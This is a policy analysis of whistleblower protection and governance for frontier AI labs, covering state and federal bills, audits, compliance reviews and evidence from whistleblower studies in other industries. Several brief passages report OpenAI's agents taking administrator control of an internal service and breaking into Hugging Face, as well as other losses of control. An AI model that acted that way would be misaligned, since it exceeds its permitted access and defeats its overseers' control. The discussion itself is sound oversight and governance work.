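Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced S. 1792, and a companion bill is before the House. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reported that 22 groups had written in support of the Senate bill to Bill Cassidy, who chairs the committee responsible for it. But in May 2026, the tracking site BillTrack50 showed no action on the bill since the Senate referred it to that committee a year earlier.

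Grassley tried twice to bypass the committee. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September he sought unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. Legal 500 still described the bill as pending on 5 November.

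Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a third proposal on 4 June, a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Sayidali and colleagues credited its whistleblower terms, and both of Grassley's versions, with using a reasonable-belief standard, protecting both internal and external reports, and barring forced arbitration. But they endorsed the House draft only "to an extent" and thought S. 1792 was stronger.

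The two representatives then split the draft into separate bills so that different committees could consider them (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which would also override state laws on frontier safety. Staff in California could therefore have less protection if Congress replaced SB 53 without keeping its whistleblower terms.

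*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the start of December Congress had not finished the defence bill, and that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. Any bill not passed by 3 January 2027, when the new Congress begins, will lapse. Grassley's bill gives the tester no protection in December 2026, but it might do reasonably well if its sponsors reintroduced it, since Democrats will control both chambers and several of them already support it.

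### The labs' own policies

Company policies can be broader than the law. A lab can promise that staff will not face retaliation for raising any concern, including one about advertising or poor record-keeping. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published a full policy when the Future of Life Institute compared the labs. Google DeepMind relies largely on Google's general code of conduct, which directs staff to managers, human resources or a compliance helpline.

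Anonymous reporting is now fairly standard, partly because SB 53 requires large developers to offer it to covered employees. OpenAI has had an anonymous hotline since 2024. In the 2025 version of its safety framework, Anthropic said that staff could anonymously report suspected breaches to its responsible scaling officer (the executive in charge of the framework), or to board members if the report was about that officer.

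Labs mostly investigate themselves. SB 53 refers to the developer's own investigation and does not require an outside one. If the tester used the hotline, people who work for the executives responsible for the launch might decide whether she was right. Sending reports about senior managers to the board helps, but directors would still depend on company staff for most of the facts. This is why the Right to Warn signatories asked for a channel to an independent organisation.

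A policy is also easier to withdraw than a law, and it may conflict with the company's other policies. OpenAI says it does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns. In October 2026 it said that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). An employee who discusses a danger with an outside safety group may break the second policy by doing what the first encourages. SB 53 overrides confidentiality rules only for disclosures to the recipients it lists, which do not include METR. Balesni's conversation with a board member about monitorability would have a better claim to protection than anything he said to Greenblatt, if he reasonably believed there was a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law.

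### Five disclosures compared

The table applies these laws to five concerns like those that staff have raised. It assumes that a covered employee in California reports each concern to an authority that the relevant law recognises, except in the EU column, where the employee works at the lab's Paris office. The table omits company policies because a broad promise against retaliation would cover all five concerns on paper.

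| Disclosure | California | Existing federal law | EU law | S. 1792, if it passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little computing power for safety | Only if the shortage breaks the lab's framework, makes a public statement misleading or creates a catastrophic danger | Only if the lab misled investors | Only if the lab therefore fails to assess or reduce systemic risks | Perhaps, if she can link the shortage to a particular danger |
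| Poor documentation | Only if it breaks the framework or another legal duty | Only if it involves a securities violation | Yes, if the AI Act requires the missing records | Usually not, unless it hides a danger or breaks federal law |
| Late system card | Yes, if the lab releases a new frontier model without the required risk report | Only if the lab misled investors | Probably not for the public card; yes for documents the lab owes the AI Office | Usually not, because the deadline is in state law |
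| Manipulative advertising | Not under SB 53; yes under the general labour code if it breaks consumer law | Only if the lab misled investors | Yes, if it breaks consumer law or the AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation | Yes, if it breaks federal consumer law |
| Known dangerous flaw before release | Yes, if the danger is catastrophic or the release would break the framework | Only if the lab misled investors | Yes, if the release is very likely to breach the duty to reduce systemic risks | Yes, if the lab failed to respond appropriately |

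California most clearly protects a tester who reports the late system card, although the dangerous flaw is much more serious. It is easy to check whether the lab missed a deadline, but the lab and the tester could argue for years about whether a virus might kill more than 50 people. A tester who found both problems would be wise to report both.

Complaints about priorities, the most common kind among the departing staff, have the weakest protection. Jan Leike's complaint about computing power is an example. OpenAI made its 20% pledge in an announcement rather than in a safety framework, and no law requires a lab to give its safety team a particular share of its chips. If a lab made the same pledge today and knowingly gave its team far less, an employee might argue that the lab had misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk, which SB 53 forbids. The lab could respond that it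 made the pledge in good faith, which is a defence if the pledge was also reasonable under the circumstances.

Zoë Hitzig's objection to advertising in ChatGPT would also have been hard to protect. She feared what OpenAI might do once it depended on ad revenue, but did not accuse it of breaking the law. An employee who later saw the company secretly use private conversations to target vulnerable people would have a much stronger case for protection, especially in Europe.

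## What studies of whistleblowers in other industries found

A ban on retaliation or an anonymous hotline helps only if people with something to report use it. California's law on frontier labs is less than a year old, so most of the evidence on what makes people speak up comes from older industries, such as banking, medicine and energy.

### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Ethan Beri, of Oxford University, and Mauricio Baker, of the research institute RAND, wrote *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* to help governments design an office to receive tips about AI companies. They drew the 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American group that works with whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. Beri spent roughly 90 minutes to three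 hours on each, mostly reading interviews and news reports, and filled in 58 fields about the person, the wrongdoing and what happened next.

He marked a field "unclear" when the sources didn't settle it, so many of the results are ranges. For example, at least 17 of the 30 people suffered retaliation and three more may have, which gives a rate of 57–67%.

| Motive | Present | Absent | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
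| Moral | 26 | 0 | 4 |
| Grudge | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Money | 8 | 22 | 0 |
| Protection or anonymity | 8 | 19 | 3 |
| Social status | 1 | 19 | 10 |

Most of the whistleblowers had more than one motive. Whistleblowers have a reason to present themselves as principled, and Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case. But motives are hard to judge from newspaper articles, and one person did most of the judging.

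Half of the 30 whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their organisation, and half went straight to an outsider. By their last report, at least 83% had gone outside. Harassment was the most common form of retaliation (27–37%), followed by unjust dismissal (20–30%), and four people received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43–57% and helped those of 17–30%. Only four people sought anonymity. All four got it at first, but Beri and Baker count two cases, those of Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, in which it was later broken.

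Beri and Baker made ten recommendations for an AI whistleblower office, which come to roughly this:

- Pay whistleblowers a share of any fine, probably more than the 10–30% that the SEC pays, and make fines large enough that breaking the law is unprofitable.
- Forbid retaliation, and offer witness protection to people who face threats of violence.
- Accept anonymous tips, through a lawyer or a secure website, and protect the office's own computers from anyone trying to identify its sources.
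- Hire enough staff to sort useful tips from useless ones.
- Publicise the office, earn people's trust, and advise those who are unsure whether they have seen a violation.

They add that a reward should always be smaller than the fine. If a $10 million fine earned the whistleblower $12 million, a company and its employee could arrange a violation, report it and split the extra $2 million.

### The people missing from the lists

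Suppose 1,000 employees discover serious wrongdoing, and 900 of them are morally troubled by it. Two hundred of the 1,000 report it, and the rest keep quiet. Ten of the 200 become famous, and six of those ten lose their jobs. The other 190 remain unknown outside their companies, and 34 of them lose their jobs.

Suppose 200 employees reported wrongdoing, 800 stayed silent, and ten of those who reported became famous. If six of the ten lost their jobs, a researcher who studies only them will conclude that 60% of whistleblowers do, even if the true figure is 40 out of 200, or 20%. The researcher may also find that nine of the ten acted on conscience. But if 720 of the 800 silent employees were just as troubled, conscience was equally common in both groups and can't explain why some people spoke.

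The famous cases might instead understate retaliation, because an employer that silences someone with a threat or a settlement keeps that person off every list of whistleblowers. People may also have kept quiet because they correctly expected to be treated worse than those who spoke.

Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only whistleblowers who got attention. They think it probably understates how often people seek anonymity, since a named person makes a better news story. They are somewhat reassured by a study of British whistleblowers that did not rely on famous cases and also found that people turn to outsiders over time.

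*Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (2010), by Aaron Kesselheim and two colleagues, covered 26 people who had exposed fraud by drug companies. Half reported stress-related health problems. All 26 had been involved in cases that recovered money, and the researchers warned that people whose cases failed may have fared worse, according to Bankhead (2010).

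### How corporate frauds come to light

A partial solution is to collect instances of wrongdoing first and then find out who exposed each one. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, did this for American companies with more than $750 million in assets. They began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004 and removed those that looked frivolous, such as suits dismissed by a court or settled for under $3 million. That left 216 alleged frauds. They read about 800 news articles on each to find out who started the chain of events that exposed it, and two people coded every case independently. They credited an edition of the Wall Street Journal with exposing Enron, rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive the press called its whistleblower.

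Someone outside the company's management and board exposed 152 of the frauds. Employees exposed 17% of these, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed about 14.5%, the media and industry regulators 13% each, auditors about 10% and the SEC 7%.

This 17% is consistent with Beri and Baker's finding that at least 90% of whistleblowers were insiders, because most large frauds come to light in ways other than insider reports. A regulator that relied mainly on staff to report trouble would miss much of it.

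Among the employees who spoke up and gave their names, 82%, or about 14 people, said that they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly as a result. That share is higher than the rate of retaliation among Beri and Baker's 30, but it includes milder consequences and rests on the employees' own allegations.

After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 strengthened protection for whistleblowers, the share of frauds that employees exposed fell from 18% to 13%. The period after the law was short and other rules changed at the same time, so the drop doesn't prove that protection is useless. Dyck and colleagues suggest that keeping a job is little comfort to employees if colleagues shun them, their promotions stop or the company goes bankrupt. The same problem could limit California's law and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, neither of which offers a reward.

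Their method leaves out frauds that were never exposed, because nobody could sue over them. It also leaves out problems that a company caught early and fixed quietly.

### Whether rewards work

Under the federal False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can receive 15–30% of the money it recovers. Such cases are common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds in their sample, compared with 14% in other industries. The gap remained after they controlled for regulation and the number of management layers in companies. Healthcare also had a lower share of frivolous lawsuits, which is evidence against the worry that rewards attract false accusations.

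This is the study's best evidence that money leads people to report fraud, but it comes from few cases. Judging from the percentages, the sample included only about 17 healthcare frauds, and employees exposed seven of them. Three successful whistleblowers received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, and few people who report an AI lab would receive that much.

In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, Leder-Luis used claims records from Medicare, the American health programme mainly for older people, to estimate that $1.9 billion in whistleblower settlements had deterred enough fraud to save the public nearly $19 billion. He chose successful lawsuits to study, so the average whistleblower lawsuit presumably saves less.

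The SEC's whistleblower programme resembles what Beri and Baker want for AI. It pays 10–30% of the money collected when a tip leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency awarded more than $60 million to 48 people that year and denied awards to 275. It can increase an award if the person also used the company's internal reporting system, and it reduced eight awards because people had waited too long to report.

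Two people sent more than half of the tips the SEC's whistleblower program received in 2024, according to Mondaq's *Top Takeaways From The Annual Report On The SEC's Whistleblower Program*, so the total is a weak measure of the program's success. The table excludes their tips where the SEC has said how many they sent. The award totals come from National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results*.

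| Fiscal year | Tips | Tips without the two people | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,354 | About 11,000 | About $600 million |
| 2024 | 24,980 | About 11,000 | $255 million |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | About 15,000 | About $60 million |
| 2026 | About 26,000 | Not given | About $158 million |

Whistleblower awards fell by about 90% in two years while tips rose. An award is a share of a sanction, so it depends on the regulator bringing a case. The SEC's enforcement actions fell from 784 in 2023 to 348 in 2026. Sorting tips may also become harder. Jarvis (2026) reports in *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* that whistleblower lawyers attribute a new surge of tips to AI.

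These totals don't show how many violations the SEC would have missed if it hadn't paid whistleblowers. The comparison between healthcare and other industries is small, but it is better evidence on that point.

### Which findings apply to AI labs

Employees learn about trouble through their normal work, while outsiders have to go looking for it. This is the finding that applies best to AI labs, and it is at least as true of a lab testing an unreleased model as of a company falsifying its accounts. The tendency to turn to outsiders also fits what AI staff have done. Jacob Coxon told his managers about his concerns before he told the public, and Alex Turner wrote to three chief executives before he resigned.

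Evidence about fraud is much less useful for understanding concerns about the future. Fraud breaks a rule and usually leaves records, whereas David Robinson fears a failure too large to learn from, which is a forecast about conduct that is mostly legal. If no rule is broken, there is no fine to fund a whistleblower's reward.

Some AI concerns resemble fraud. A lab that misstates its test results or misses the legal deadline for a risk report has broken a rule, and the violation can be proved from dates and files. Rewards for whistleblowers might well expose more of these cases, but they could also draw attention to small, easily proved violations and away from larger dangers that are harder to prove.

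The closest precedents for forecasts of harm are probably cases about safety, which made up a fifth of Beri and Baker's sample. The sample includes David Lochridge, who warned OceanGate about its Titan submersible years before it imploded in 2023. His case shows that a forecast can be specific enough to check, since engineers could have tested the hull, whereas a claim like "This lab's culture is broken" is much harder to investigate.

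In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposed a way to handle forecasts in an AI project run by the US government. Staff would get protection if they reasonably believed that speaking up would reduce the chance of a catastrophe. A dissent channel would have to resolve each dispute as well as record it, and a representative could argue the case so the dissenter stayed anonymous. Nobody has tested this at a lab, and whoever resolved the disputes would still have to decide which forecasts to believe.

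An AI researcher's equity can be worth far more than a whistleblower reward. Daniel Kokotajlo risked perhaps $2 million in equity when he left OpenAI. The maximum fine under California's law is $1 million, so even a 30% share would be only $300,000. Under the SEC's rules, the whistleblower would get nothing, because the sanction has to exceed $1 million. A reward of $300,000 would hardly tempt a senior researcher, although it might help a junior employee or a contractor.

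Employees who own shares might watch their company more closely to protect their investment. Dyck and colleagues tested a version of this idea by counting employees as investors at companies where the average worker held more than $6,699 in stock options, and their results did not change. Equity worth millions could have a stronger effect, but it could just as easily make people keep quiet until they can sell.

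AI researchers can also find other work more easily than most whistleblowers. The lawyer for James Bingham, who exposed accounting fraud at Xerox, said Bingham would "never get a job in Corporate America again". Jan Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of criticising OpenAI. The career damage found in the older studies is therefore probably worse than a well-known researcher would face. It may be closer to what would happen to someone less famous, or to anyone who wants to keep building frontier models, since only a handful of companies build them and their staff know one another. Researchers who can easily find another job may also resign when they would otherwise have filed a report.

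Half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost that client within about a year, compared with roughly 15% when someone else exposed it. After 2002, independent directors chose the auditors and the law gave auditors more responsibility, and the share of exposed frauds that auditors brought to light rose from 6% to 24%. Dyck and colleagues couldn't tell which change was responsible. Still, outside evaluators now work at OpenAI and Anthropic, and any who need a lab's permission to return next year are in much the same position as auditors before 2002.

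Trust may be the easiest thing to measure. At least 12 of Beri and Baker's 30 whistleblowers reported despite doubting that anyone would act. A lab could ask its staff whether they know how to report a danger and whether they would expect anything to come of it. The results could be skewed, because employees who distrust their company may ignore its survey, while a campaign group's survey may attract mostly critics. An outside body could reduce both problems by inviting a random sample of staff and publishing how many replied.

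## What insider criticism should change: the governance arguments

Even a perfect survey of lab staff would only show how many are worried. People who find the worries reasonable disagree about what to do. Some want better checks inside the labs, while others want binding laws or a slower pace for the whole industry. Sceptics think the warnings justify none of these changes.

### Internal audit

Jonas Schuett, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that labs should set up internal audit teams, as most listed companies already have. An internal audit team checks whether a company manages its risks properly. It is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. The people who build a product remain responsible for its risks, and specialists such as safety and legal staff advise and challenge them. The auditors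 can check the work of both groups because they take no part in it.

Suppose a lab's rules require staff to finish certain tests before a launch. An internal auditor could review the records of the last ten launches, find that two went ahead with tests unfinished, and tell the directors.

An audit team could have helped OpenAI's board in 2023. An auditor could have checked, without asking Sam Altman, whether GPT-4 Turbo had skipped its safety review.

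Schuett also suggests that internal auditors could take reports from whistleblowers. He accepts that audits slow work down, that auditors may not be good enough to spot a problem, and that senior managers can capture the audit team. Capture is probably the most serious problem, because the auditors are employees and may own shares. Studies in other industries link internal audit with better fraud prevention, but well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors in the first place.

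### Outside reviews and what staff leave out

An outside reviewer has less to lose than an insider. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, which Schuett and Miles Brundage wrote with 12 others, proposes that independent firms check whether a lab follows its own safety framework. This compliance review differs from an adequacy review, which assesses whether following the framework would keep people safe. A lab whose framework promises very little can pass a compliance review and still fail an adequacy review.

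The reviewer might turn the framework into a list of specific controls and look for evidence of each. In the paper's most modest version, a large accounting firm reads the lab's policies and organisation charts, and the lab announces only that a review took place. A lab that chose this version could truthfully advertise an outside review that had checked very little. In the fullest version, accountants and technical experts examine code and monitoring systems every year, and the lab publishes a summary and delays some launches until it complies in key areas.

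Employees can also undermine a thorough review by censoring themselves. Suppose a framework requires staff to investigate every security alert, and the records show that an engineer closed one within an hour. She remembers her manager telling her to let the test carry on. But a launch is days away, the value of her colleagues' shares depends on it, and a company lawyer is in the room, so she says the team followed the procedure. The reviewer reports that the lab complied. This review is worse than none because the board now trusts the lab more than before.

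The paper also cites research suggesting that employees who hide problems from senior management may still tell a reviewer about them. Whether they do probably depends on whether they expect their managers to find out. The paper suggests that labs prevent leaks by logging which files reviewers open, escorting them around the building and vetting them like new employees, but some of these measures would also help a manager work out who had talked. Reviewers could partly solve this by choosing interviewees at random, seeing them alone and relying on system logs where they can. OpenAI's terms for its embedded evaluators do the opposite by including a list of approved employees.

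### Illinois' SB 315

A lab can cancel a voluntary review or ignore its results. Illinois became the first state to require annual audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. New York had required only one audit, when a developer first became large enough for the state's law to apply, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

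SB 315's audit duty covers the same large developers as California's SB 53. Independent auditors must check each year whether the developer follows its own safety framework. The developer must publish a redacted summary and report to Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general. The audits don't start until 2028, but a ban on false statements about catastrophic risk takes effect in January 2027 (National Law Review, *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, 2026).

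TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that Illinois would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations". This criticism is fair for adequacy reviews but weaker for compliance audits, which mainly check whether a lab did what it said it would. The bigger problem is that a lab can write an undemanding framework. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the OpenAI framework mostly governed releases, so an audit that summer might have found no breach.

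Illinois partly dealt with this by requiring frameworks to cover a lab's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight (Hunton, *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, 2026). An auditor could then check whether staff had followed their lab's framework.

OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. OpenAI called it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country", as quoted in Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Labs that had already published frameworks had little reason to oppose a requirement to publish one, but annual audits were a new burden, so their support has some significance.

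### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It would apply at the same computing threshold as SB 315 but set stricter duties for companies that spend more. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes two higher tiers, measured over the previous three years:

- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending would need an annual audit of whether it followed its framework.
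- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending would also have to hire a federally licensed verifier. The verifier would judge continuously whether the company's safeguards were adequate, including those for models it used only internally.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give auditors access to unredacted records, systems and staff. A lab could require auditors to read documents on its premises without taking notes. The lab would pay the auditor but could not tie the fee to the result, and neither could have a financial interest in the other. The audit clause would not stop a lab from choosing a more agreeable auditor the following year. This is a serious gap because auditors who exposed a client's fraud often later lost that client.

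The bill would also require a lab to report a loss of control to a new Commerce Department official within 72 hours. OpenAI found on 5 July 2026 that its agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. A report would have been due by 8 July, and the agents were inside Hugging Face by 11 July. OpenAI might have argued that a misbehaving test was not a loss of control, and officials might have been too slow to act. But a report would at least have let someone outside the company ask why it had resumed testing.

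If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary could suspend its development or use, initially for up to 45 days. Violating the order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day.

The standard for adequate safeguards is harder to apply. A model would pass if its expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model had a one in 1,000 chance of contributing to an attack that killed 100,000 people, an expected loss of 100 lives. It would pass if its developer predicted that it would save 200 lives by speeding up medical research. But both figures would be guesses, and the developer would have supplied much of the evidence for them.

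Charlie Bullock, of LawAI, called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", but said it had flaws. The quotation comes from *What They're Saying*, a collection of favorable comments that Lori Trahan's office compiled.

### Federal pre-emption of state law

The most disputed part of the bill is pre-emption, where a federal law overrides state laws. The July version would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office said the clause was aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and SB 315.

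Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues that companies need one consistent standard and that conflicting state rules hurt small firms most. His group estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of this is extra tax revenue that the group, using its own assumptions, expects from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, not just the frontier laws. The frontier laws apply to only a handful of very rich companies and closely resemble one another, so the argument about small firms hardly applies to them.

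Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, opposes broad pre-emption because states may need to respond to new dangers quickly. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Alan Butler, of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, welcomed the bill but wanted state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements were ready, because labs would have a year after the bill became law to publish their federal frameworks.

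Trahan has since moved closer to the critics' position. On 19 November she released an outline under which federal law would override only weaker state laws. This is probably a better compromise than the July version, although someone would still have to decide which law was stronger. For example, a state might require more frequent audits than the federal law but give the auditors less access.

### Where the bill stood in December 2026

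The FRONTIER Act had not passed either chamber. Saxena reported that Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. By 1 December, Trahan had not released the full text of her new version, and Obernolte had not signed on to it. Lau and colleagues write that the new version would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

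The midterm elections improved the prospects for stricter rules in 2027. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans, and President Trump could veto the bills they passed. In February, his administration called Fiefia's bill on frontier models in Utah "unfixable", and it died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

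Some proposals go further than audits. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a system in which a developer would need a regulator's permission before training a very large model and again before releasing it, much as aircraft makers do. David Robinson's comparison with nuclear power suggests a similar system. But the regulator would need tests that reliably show a model is safe, which nobody has yet. *Certified Safe* acknowledges this, and also that a company might evade the rules by using an unapproved model internally.

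### "Pacing the Frontier"

Audits would not satisfy someone who thinks labs are building dangerous systems faster than anyone can learn to control them. That person might prefer the approach of "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 lab employees, including some senior researchers, asked for tools to slow the automated development of AI.

Jasmine Wang's guess is that 8–10% of frontier lab staff signed the letter, which would mean those labs employ roughly 13,000 to 16,000 people in total. That share is far below the 97% of OpenAI employees who threatened to resign over Altman's dismissal in 2023, so nobody can claim that the letter represents most staff. But it probably understates agreement, because some people who shared the concern would have worried about their careers or never seen the letter. The letter also asked for the ability to slow down, which is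 less than a pause, and an employee could want that ability without thinking it was time to use it.

The companies have endorsed part of this. Anthropic and OpenAI both back an option to pause if their rivals, including Chinese labs, stop too, and Dario Amodei has called for an industry-wide slowdown.

Critics who want a law or a treaty have good reason to welcome lab executives' support for a slowdown. Politicians find it much easier to regulate an industry that asks for regulation, and employees can support a slowdown more safely when their chief executive does. But a company would say the same thing whether or not it meant to act, so critics who distrust the labs have reason to worry. Executives who endorse a slowdown may also gain influence over its terms, and could favour rules that their own companies already meet.

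A lab could show that its commitment is real, not just convenient, by paying for research into how to verify a pause or giving inspectors the records they would need. It could do either without waiting for its rivals.

### The sceptics

Some people suspect that warnings of catastrophe are a kind of advertising. A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling customers how good it is, and Anthropic made a similar claim about Mythos and hacking. Trump went further in a post quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them, and called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a hoax.

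The theory that AI companies' warnings are advertising explains company statements better than it explains staff resignations. Jacob Coxon gave up a salary and unvested shares to say that his employer was behaving irresponsibly, which is hard to explain as an attempt to sell its products. A warning can also be good marketing and still be true. OpenAI's agents, for example, did break into another company.

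A second objection is that caution will hand the lead to China. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said Congress should not "smother American innovation", and Trump claimed that China would do nothing to stand in the way of AI. This is a strong argument against a slowdown by American labs alone, as the labs concede in their own conditions for slowing down. It is a much weaker argument against audits. If a company spends $10 billion on development over three years and pays auditors $50 million, the audits cost half of 1% of its development spending. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, replies that dealing with China is part of making AI safe. He plans a bill to let American labs work with Chinese ones on shared safety tests.

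Outside reviewers might also leak secrets. The paper on compliance reviews cites a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. That is about a dozen a year across all of them, so the risk to any one lab seems small, although a stolen frontier model could do unusual damage. Critics can also reply that some of them, such as Leopold Aschenbrenner and William Saunders, had already complained about weak security. A competent reviewer might find such weaknesses before spies do.

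Finally, opponents of new rules can argue that markets and existing law are enough. Customers may avoid a lab with a record of accidents, and existing laws can be powerful, as Anthropic's copyright settlement with authors showed. But courts mostly act after the damage, and a company cannot fully compensate the victims of a disaster that costs more than it owns. Customers also can't respond to accidents they don't know about, and by California's count OpenAI had told the public about only about a third of its losses of control.

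Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, draw the opposite conclusion from the recent incidents. They want a federal programme to test AI systems and wrote that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough."

### Present harms against catastrophic ones

Gretchen Krueger asked people not to treat concerns about AI as disconnected, but the argument over the federal bill shows how remedies can set one group of critics against another. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act combined national rules on catastrophic risk with a three-year block on state laws about how developers build models. Sacha Haworth, of the Tech Oversight Project, said it traded away state protections for children, consumers and civil rights and got nothing in return, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Public Citizen called it "a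 disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating" in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026).

Haworth overstated the point somewhat, because the draft kept general privacy, consumer and civil rights law. But Trahan's office confirmed that the draft would have overridden a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru had argued in 2021 for documenting such data. In effect, the draft would have given one group of critics a remedy it wanted while taking one away from another group.

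The July bill largely fixed this by limiting pre-emption to rules about catastrophic risk and keeping state protections for minors. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, then supported the bill, according to a statement published by Capitol Releases.

Laws against present harms have had a harder time in some states. Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024, covered systems used in decisions about jobs, housing and credit. In May 2026, after lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, the state replaced it with a version that EPIC says removed "many important safety and testing requirements" (Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026)). The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 the same month with almost no opposition. SB 315 probably met less resistance partly because it burdens a few developers, some of which supported it, while Colorado's law reached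 thousands of ordinary businesses.

| Remedy | Inequality, rights and the environment | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Yes, if the board tells auditors to check for them | Yes |
| Compliance reviews of safety frameworks | Hardly, because frameworks set few limits on them | Yes |
| SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act | Only indirectly, through more openness | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Mostly when a lab breaks the law | In some places, even when it does not |
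| A slower pace | Partly: less new demand for power, but no help with models already in use | Yes, if rivals slow down too |
| Data-centre disclosure | Yes, on energy, water and emissions | No |

Internal audit is probably the easiest remedy for both groups to share. An auditor could check OpenAI's promise to keep advertisements separate from ChatGPT's answers much as they would check a promise to test whether a model can help with biological weapons.

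A law can also combine the two sets of concerns. Fiefia's Utah bill would have required large developers to publish a public safety plan and, for popular chatbots, a child protection plan. It would also have let whistleblowers sue. He plans to reintroduce it next session.

Critics still compete for lawmakers' time, and those who warn of catastrophe do not always get it. Coxon's resignation made extinction the main subject in Washington in September. By November, 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and voters had passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect households from the cost of powering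 data centres, a stage no bill on frontier safety had reached.
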